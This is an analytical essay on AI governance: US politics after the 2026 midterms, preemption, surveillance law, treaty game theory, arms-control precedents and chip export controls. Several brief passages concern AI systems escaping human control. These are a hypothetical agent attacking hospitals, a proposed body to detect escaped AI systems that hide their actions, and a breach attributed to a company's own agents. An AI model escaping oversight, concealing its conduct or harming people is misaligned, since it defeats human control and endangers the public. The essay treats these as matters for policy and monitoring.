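In an NBC exit poll reported in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Other accounts say the question also covered AI. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and three-quarters would oppose a new data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports big majorities against local construction. Voters approved about 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

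Much of this concern has little to do with catastrophe. People associate data centres with higher electricity bills, noise and lost jobs, and may vote against one without having an opinion about engineered viruses. A local building ban also wouldn't stop a developer from testing a dangerous model in another state. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, dismissed talk of an "AI election" as wish-casting and called the result a verdict on Trump and the economy. That interpretation suits the industry, but voters did rank the economy as a bigger concern than data centres.

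Congress has moved fastest on the costs that voters can see. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a building permit bill that would also protect electricity customers from some data centre costs, as Crowell & Moring report. No bill on frontier model safety has come close to such a vote. Members have proposed many different bills, including compulsory "kill switches", a ban on superintelligence and new rights to sue. They can satisfy worried voters by sponsoring any of these, even though doing so brings none of them closer to the 60 votes usually needed to advance a bill in the Senate.

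### Who should write the law?

Several congressional committees can claim jurisdiction over AI. The Senate Banking Committee questioned the head of Nvidia about chips in December, while the Commerce Committee deals with technology and the Intelligence Committee with foreign threats. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates for majority leader on 19 November that the Senate was acting too slowly. He suggested a select committee on AI with the resources to keep up with the technology.

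One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others made no sense. Some incoming committee leaders in the House were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. On 1 December the Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their Senate leader, and he had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

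These disputes matter because much of a chair's power comes from deciding which bills get a hearing. A new committee could build expertise and attract public attention. But Hickenlooper wants it to complement the existing committees, and without the power to send bills to the full Senate, it would only give legislators one more group to consult.

### Should federal law override the states?

Under preemption, a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. Companies would like one set of rules instead of separate ones in California, New York and Illinois. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

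A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from imposing stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them. Suppose Congress gives companies seven days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Companies in New York would get seven days if the federal law is a ceiling, but would still have to report within 72 hours if it is a floor. Someone who wants strict oversight may therefore reasonably prefer no federal law to a weak one that sets a ceiling, so legislators who all favour regulation can vote against each other's bills.

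This dispute has already divided the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. The new version would reassure states with strong laws but would give companies less reason to want the bill.

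Uniform rules are the most valuable thing Congress can offer the industry, so the most likely compromise is probably a strict federal law that replaces the state ones. Trump might find that easier to sign than one that only sets a minimum for the states. Advocates of regulation would then have to trust Congress to keep the law up to date, since the states could no longer update the rules themselves.

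### Political money on both sides

Two rival networks of political groups spent heavily on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI safety advocates funded Public First, which wants stricter rules.

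| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's success rate doesn't show that it changed many results, because it often backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal records that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had spent far more on primaries, including $21.3 million on one Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost that primary in June, even though Public First spent more for him than Leading the Future spent against him.

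The race also produced a backlash at OpenAI, where employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Wealthy donors have many interests besides AI, so we can't treat all of this money as opposition to AI rules.

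Money is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one, because an opponent needs to win at only one stage. Suppose a bill has to get through five stages, from committee to the president's desk, and has a 70 per cent chance at each. If the stages are independent, its overall chance is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17 per cent.

An opponent who halves the chance at just one stage reduces the overall chance of passage to about 8 per cent. Leading the Future's allies in safe seats could help it do this, even though they would have won without its support.

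### Technologists who ask for restraint

Some of the people Congress would oversee want more restraint. Employees of AI companies called for it in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. AP reports that many industry leaders also said in the autumn that governments could play a crucial role in supervising AI development, though it was unclear how much oversight they would accept.

The letter is evidence that some of the demand for restraint comes from people who know the technology well. It doesn't show how common this view is, because signers of an open letter are not a random sample of their colleagues. The protest against Brockman's donation is stronger evidence in one respect, because it changed what a senior executive did with his money.

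Neither is evidence that technologists would accept oversight of themselves. An engineer can want every company to slow down and still object to background checks or computer monitoring. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so its employees have a good reason to want a law that binds everyone.

### Why prevention wins few votes

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and bring the public $3.4 billion in benefits, or $10 for each of about 340 million Americans. Each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone would write to a senator over $10.

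This explanation applies less to AI than to, say, subsidies for sugar growers, because voters have noticed AI and some of the companies are paying to promote regulation. But voters have focused mostly on data centres, and the details of an audit rule still interest mainly the companies it would bind.

Politicians also get little credit for disasters that never happen. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Floods come often enough for people to see that a dam has worked. Voters would have less evidence that an AI safety law had worked, so politicians would find it even harder to take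 credit for one.

A lack of expertise also slows legislators. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In 2023 Schumer tried to educate senators about AI through nine private forums, which led to a report calling for at least $32 billion in spending over three years. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame this secrecy for the failure of later bills, because neither the press nor the public could follow the arguments. They are right that public hearings would have left a better record, but Congress has debated a general privacy law in public for more than twenty years without passing one.

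The new Congress will know more about AI, because its members will include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led work on major AI laws in California and Colorado. They will still face the objection that a rule would help China catch up. Opponents can raise this against any rule, because almost every rule slows somebody down a little.

### Europe's delay

The European Union, which has no presidential veto or 60-vote rule, passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the EU postponed the rules to December 2027. It also extended the deadline for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028.

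The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. Large companies had also lobbied for a pause, and European leaders feared falling behind the United States and China. The practical problems were real, but a legislature under less commercial pressure might have chosen a shorter delay.

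The delay did not affect the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are the ones that deal with catastrophic risk, so it is better evidence of how fragile new regulation is than of Europe's attitude to disasters. Postponing a rule before it takes effect is politically easy because nobody is used to its protection yet. A job applicant wrongly rejected by software in 2027 may never learn that the rules could have helped.

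### Regulating companies or being watched

Most polls on AI regulation are about rules for companies. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast".

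People are much less willing to accept checks on themselves. In the summer of 2025, Britain began requiring websites with pornography and certain other harmful material to verify users' ages, and the polling company Ipsos asked British adults about the requirement. In 2023, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked Americans about a measure close to Bostrom's "freedom tags".

| Poll | Measure | Response |
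|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Rules for AI safety, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| Ipsos, 2025 | Age checks on websites with harmful material | About 70% in favour |
| Ipsos, 2025 | Proving one's own age to use a messaging app | Under 40% likely to do it |
| Cato Institute, 2023 | Government cameras in every home, to reduce abuse and other crime | 14% in favour, 75% against |

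These polls covered different countries and different dangers, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. None mentioned a weapon that could kill millions, and people might accept more intrusion to prevent that. Still, the gap between the two Ipsos answers suggests people can support a check in general but avoid it when it applies to them. A poll on chatbots should therefore ask whether people would let a company scan their own conversations for signs of a planned attack.

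Public consent looks secure for oversight of companies but weak for monitoring of the public. A government that introduced such monitoring could expect people to resist or evade it.

### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches and often requires the police to get a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. If that rule applied to everything a company holds, the government could obtain chatbot conversations without a warrant unless a statute forbade it.

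The Court limited this principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI had used a court order that required less evidence than a warrant to obtain 127 days of records showing where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been. Five of the nine justices held that this was a search and generally needed a warrant, because the records gave an almost complete account of his movements and people can hardly live without a phone. They left the older decisions in place and allowed exceptions for emergencies.

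A person's conversations with a chatbot can reveal more than their movements, so the reasoning in *Carpenter* seems to protect those conversations too. But the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so OpenAI can scan conversations under its own policies. If Congress ordered every company to do so, a court might treat the companies as agents of the government and each scan as a search without a warrant. This is one reason American law makes companies report child abuse images they know about but doesn't make them look for any.

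Inspecting businesses is easier. Officials can inspect some closely regulated ones, such as gun dealers and mines, without a warrant. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police demand to see hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Congress could give AI developers that chance with little added burden.

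The Court has also left some room for emergencies. In 2000 it banned police roadblocks that searched for drugs, but said the Constitution would almost certainly allow a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. Permanent monitoring of everyone would be hard to justify on that ground, because most of the time no attack is imminent.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, could limit rules on publishing AI models. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it or post it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech, and three years later an appeal panel agreed that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained that speech. The appeal court then withdrew the panel's decision so that more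 judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they reached a decision. Other courts have since accepted that code is speech but let the government regulate what the code does.

A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, so they look less like speech than Bernstein's program did. A company that publishes them so that researchers can study the model could still argue that it is sharing knowledge. A law that requires a licence to train a model, or forbids leaving its weights unprotected, would be easier to defend because it regulates conduct rather than speech.

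It is uncertain whether courts would protect the publication of AI model weights, and this matters because keeping dangerous weights private is one of the main ways to avoid monitoring ordinary users. If courts did protect publication, the government would have more reason to monitor the people who download the weights, but the Fourth Amendment would restrict how it could do so.

### Would a disaster change this?

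A disaster makes the danger visible and can hurry legislators into agreement. Two American laws show how differently this can turn out.

| | USA PATRIOT Act | Drug amendments of 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people | A sedative that harmed over 10,000 babies, mostly outside the US |
| Time until the law | 45 days | About three months after the story became prominent |
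| Earlier preparation | Powers that officials had already asked for | Nearly three years of hearings and drafts |
| What happened later | Congress cut back some surveillance powers | Companies must still prove that new drugs work |

Doctors abroad prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it because she wanted better evidence of its safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry, mainly over its prices, and his bill was in trouble. After the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress revived the bill and passed it unanimously. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked before they sold it. Thalidomide's problem was safety, so legislators had used the scandal to pass a reform they were already considering.

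The PATRIOT Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1. Congress later restricted the power used for the mass collection of telephone records, then let it lapse. Public support for surveillance also fell. In 2011, 47 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC they favoured reading emails between people outside the United States without a warrant in response to threats, compared with 27 per cent in 2021.

Many other parts of the PATRIOT Act survive, including banks' duty to verify their customers' identity. In both laws, some of the most durable rules are public and apply to companies, while the telephone programme was secret and covered ordinary people. Two laws are too few to establish a pattern, and the drug rules also had the advantage of an experienced agency to enforce them. A law's survival also doesn't prove that it was wise. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the drug amendments had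 sharply reduced the number of new medicines for little benefit, though others dispute how much of the fall they caused.

Disasters do not always lead to new laws. In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. But in April 2013 a bill to extend the checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. An AI bill with broad public support could fail in the same way.

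The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and has so far led to proposals but no law. A scandal in autumn 2026 had a quicker effect. After reports that Nvidia's chief executive had a close relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. As in 1962, legislators already had drafts to work from.

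The response to a real AI disaster would probably depend on who seemed responsible. If a company's own agents had caused it, Congress could take up the FRONTIER Act or something like it. If one person had caused it at home with an open-weight model, halting a company's next release would seem irrelevant, and the public would be more likely to demand surveillance of users. Much less preparatory work exists on how to do that safely, and 45 days would be very little time to design independent inspection, divided keys and limits on what officials could see.

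## Why is it hard to extend across countries?

Even a well-designed American law would bind only people and companies within reach of American courts. A pathogen can cross any border, and anyone with an internet connection can download an AI model from a country that allows its publication.

### One country is enough

Suppose a new technology lets anyone start a pandemic, and every country except one watches its people so closely that nobody can attack from its territory. The remaining country has 10 million people. On Bostrom's guess of one attacker per million people, the number of attackers who are free to act falls from 8,000 to ten. This would make the world much safer if each attacker could destroy only one city, but hardly any safer if a single release could kill billions. Some attackers from elsewhere might also move to the unmonitored country.

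In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem with an imaginary island, where each resident builds a dyke along one stretch of the coast. The sea gets in over the lowest dyke, however high the others are. Bans on publishing dangerous AI models have a similar weakness, because one country that allows publication undoes every other country's ban.

The argument is weaker where attackers need something from abroad. A country with no chip factories or DNA suppliers can't shelter many dangerous projects if foreign sellers refuse to supply them. The few countries that make these inputs can then protect the rest without everyone's agreement.

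Bostrom's hardest case is a free country that refuses on principle to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. If one misuse could kill billions, he would regard this country as a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it were otherwise admirably governed. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and thinks other countries would have reason to complain.

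They would, but the country could make two good replies. It could offer the same protection by other means, which Bostrom's argument allows if those means are almost perfectly reliable. For a pathogen that nobody can make without ordering DNA, strict screening of DNA orders might be enough. The country could also point out that a world able to force surveillance on every country would have something close to the global government that Caplan fears.

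Neither reply would help if people could make the weapon from household materials. The other countries would then have to accept the danger or coerce the one that refused. Bostrom notes that, in theory, a dominant superpower could impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. But the country that refuses might be a superpower, such as the United States, which has strong constitutional limits on searches and thousands of nuclear weapons.

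### When would two rivals hold back?

Countries may also refuse oversight because they hope to gain an advantage. The table shows an invented example in which two states each decide whether to restrain their development of dangerous AI or race ahead. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to state A, and the second is its value to state B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
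| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. A treaty without inspections doesn't change these payoffs.

Now suppose that inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating early enough for the other state to catch up, after which both race and get 1. A state that cheats can expect 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and the other state can expect 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

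| With inspections | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.2 |
| A races | 2.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Restraint is now stable, because neither state gains by cheating on a partner that keeps the agreement. But racing is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Inspections therefore work only if each side also believes that the other will take part. O'Gara and colleagues argue that suspicion can start a race even if nobody has cheated, and they hope that chips able to prove how they have been used would reduce this suspicion.

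How good the inspections must be depends on what the states think they could win. If *p* is the chance of detection, restraint is stable when

3 > 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, so *p* > 1/3.

If each state thinks winning the race is worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors need to catch more than 78 per cent of cheats. If each instead thinks it would probably lose control of its own AI, and so values winning at only 2, restraint is stable without any inspections. People who disagree about AI treaties may therefore partly be disagreeing about what the winner of a race would get.

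### What earlier inspectors could see

Governments have negotiated over dangerous technologies since 1946, with very different results.

| Agreement | What inspectors could check | Who could refuse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (proposed 1946) | All dangerous nuclear work, from the mines onwards | Any state, by rejecting the plan | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Nuclear material in member states without the bomb | The five recognised nuclear powers, and states that stayed out or left | Nine states have nuclear weapons today |
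| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Nothing | Everyone | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Declared weapons, chemical plants and, on request, any other site | In law, only states that stayed out | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear facilities. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. An AI treaty could fail over the same question of which side must act first. China might refuse to open its data centres while American companies kept their lead, and the United States might refuse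 to give up that lead before inspections began.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors keep account of countries' uranium and plutonium. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The International Atomic Energy Agency then sought wider powers to visit undeclared sites, but states could choose whether to grant them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Large AI projects, like nuclear programmes, depend on a scarce physical input from a few factories. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability might halve every eight months, which isn't true of the plutonium needed for a bomb.

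Synthetic biology has most in common with the weapons covered by the Biological Weapons Convention. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and someone can destroy a stock of germs before an inspection and regrow it afterwards. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets and biodefence research.

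The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more hopeful model for companies that sell AI computing or synthetic DNA. It covers a large civilian industry that also has secrets to protect, and managers can cover equipment or documents unrelated to an inspection. Members also may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside the treaty, so staying out costs money. A similar rule could apply to suppliers of DNA synthesisers and AI chips.

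The convention's strongest power, which lets any member demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, has never been used. Even when inspectors discover a violation, other governments have to be willing to act on it. Investigators found that Syrian government forces had used sarin and chlorine, but Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect its ally.

These agreements mainly restrain governments, but in 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to pass and enforce laws against private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This is the existing rule closest to Bostrom's demand that no country be a haven, though many states have been slow to comply.

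### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty on AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. The institute's researchers believe that developing such AI with current methods would risk human extinction.

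They argue for including every country because those left out would catch up quickly. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might reach the same level in only about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the delay would probably last a couple of years.

The draft sets two limits on the computing power used to train a model. The costs below use the earlier assumptions about chip speed and rental prices.

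| Operations used in training | Rule | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No restrictions | Under $14,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Over $1.4 million |

The treaty would be far stricter than any current law. California's rules begin at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban training. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, but people could keep using existing AI.

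Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. Twenty sets of 16 chips used together could reach the upper limit in three months. Scher and colleagues would therefore supplement inspections by using power consumption, whistleblowers and spies to look for hidden chips.

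They would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit others later. If a country refused, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and could ultimately disrupt its AI project. A country that had no part in writing the rules might find this hard to accept.

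Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, could expose sensitive information and would create some risk of authoritarian rule. They also say the political will does not yet exist. Their plan is well suited to a world in which leaders already believe winning the race would be disastrous. It would be much harder to enforce if a major power still thought it could control superintelligence.

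Other plans rely less on trust. Barnett and colleagues consider a worldwide halt to chip-making, in which each country could check for itself that its rivals had stopped. They also describe a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for states to threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. This wouldn't require a treaty, but a state that mistook an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project might attack it and start a war.

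*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international monitoring body that could begin work without any government's permission. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, it suggests that analysts look for AI systems that have escaped human control. They would use conversations that users have published, public internet records and signs that a system is hiding what it does. The body would be a network of organisations independent of AI companies and of any single country, with philanthropic funding at first.

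Bollinger and colleagues admit that public information alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because the best evidence is in companies' private records. The body would have even more trouble finding a secret military project that stayed off the public internet. But the body could still warn governments about dangers they had missed, or give them a reason to demand access to companies' records.

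### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries most important to any AI treaty, agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a first exchange in September, while Beijing was offering open-source AI to the rest of the world.

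Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. They established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

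An incident channel could be useful even between rivals. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick call might stop China from treating it as an act of war. But each government would decide what to report, and it couldn't report an incident that the company had not yet discovered. OpenAI, for example, was slow to trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agents.

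Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China said only that the countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

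Neither the US nor China has explained what counts as a major military action or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be exceptionally difficult because an inspector who found an AI system in a drone could not tell from the hardware whether a human would approve each strike, and a software update could remove the approval requirement overnight.

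The talks are still building expectations, which the second payoff table shows to be worthwhile, but they do not yet provide any of the inspections assumed in that table. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA, although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

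### Chips that cross borders

Export controls are a practical test of whether a government can control AI beyond its borders. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. The range is so wide because little is known about where the chips are.

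Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, is under investigation over allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them. The allegations remain unproven, but the delay suggests that suspicion alone is not enough to stop the trade quickly.

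Chinese developers could also avoid importing chips by renting them in another country. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless they have their headquarters in the United States. The government extended its controls to these countries because it cannot be sure what happens to chips there. O'Gara and colleagues had suggested location checks to avoid this kind of extension. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

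Government-approved chip exports may matter more than smuggling. According to Lau and colleagues, records released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has halted deliveries of its H200 chips to China. If all 880,000 had arrived and matched the chip in the earlier examples, they could have run about 27 projects of 10²⁶ operations at once. Stopping all smuggling would achieve little if the government licensed exports on that scale.

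Other governments have their own interests. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports an American warning that China could seize the assets of companies that obey US export controls. China replied that its rules did not target any particular country and accused Washington of double standards. A company with factories in both countries might therefore be unable to obey both governments.

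Even allies may object to export controls. The foreign minister of the Netherlands, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is based, said that such controls were a Dutch decision and opposed an American bill to tighten them, according to elbalad.news' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Control is possible because a few countries host the key suppliers, but this also allows those countries to refuse.

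Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop domestic alternatives, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will lose much of its ability to enforce limits from outside and will need an agreement with China instead. Export controls are therefore best seen as a way to gain time for negotiations, although they also make them more tense.

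### What societies accept

Chip controls place few demands on ordinary people, but a treaty requiring countries to monitor their own citizens would also have to work in countries with very different views on whom privacy should protect people from.

| | Limits on companies | Limits on the state |
|---|---|---|
| China | A 2021 law restricts how they collect and use personal data | Weak, and organisations must assist intelligence work |
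| European Union | They need a legal basis for every use of personal data | Courts forbid routine storage of everyone's phone and internet records |
| United States | No general federal privacy law | Police often need a warrant, but foreigners abroad have less protection |

In 2020 the EU's highest court said governments facing a serious threat to national security could order companies to store everyone's communications data for a limited time. Bostrom's permanent monitoring would pass that test only if the threat were also permanent.

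Differences between these laws also make it hard to share information. In 2015 and again in 2020, the same court struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. An international register of cloud customers could reveal someone who had split a large AI project among several countries, but it would probably face the same challenge.

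Public attitudes differed across countries during the Covid pandemic, when the danger was real. In 2020 Genia Kostka and Sabrina Habich-Sobiegalla surveyed people in China, Germany and the United States about contact-tracing apps and found much more acceptance in China. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a government policy, so the true gap could be smaller.

Even democracies differ in how much surveillance they accept. During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Korea let health officials trace infected people through card payments and phone locations, under powers it had expanded after an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015. Norway withdrew its first tracing app in June 2020 after the data protection authority objected that it collected too much information. South Korea's recent experience of a similar virus may help explain the difference.

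Surveys may also exaggerate what people will do. In the spring of 2020, Samuel Altmann and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States about a tracing app. About three-quarters said they would definitely or probably install it. France launched its app that June, and after three weeks less than 3 per cent of the population had downloaded it. The survey had asked about a hypothetical app, and many people may have disliked the real one or seen less need for it as infections fell.

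A treaty could allow for these differences by setting a required result and letting each country choose its methods. China might scan conversations, while Germany licensed laboratories. But other countries would then have to check that both methods worked. This would be harder than counting the chips in a data centre, because inspectors can't count the attackers a country has failed to notice.
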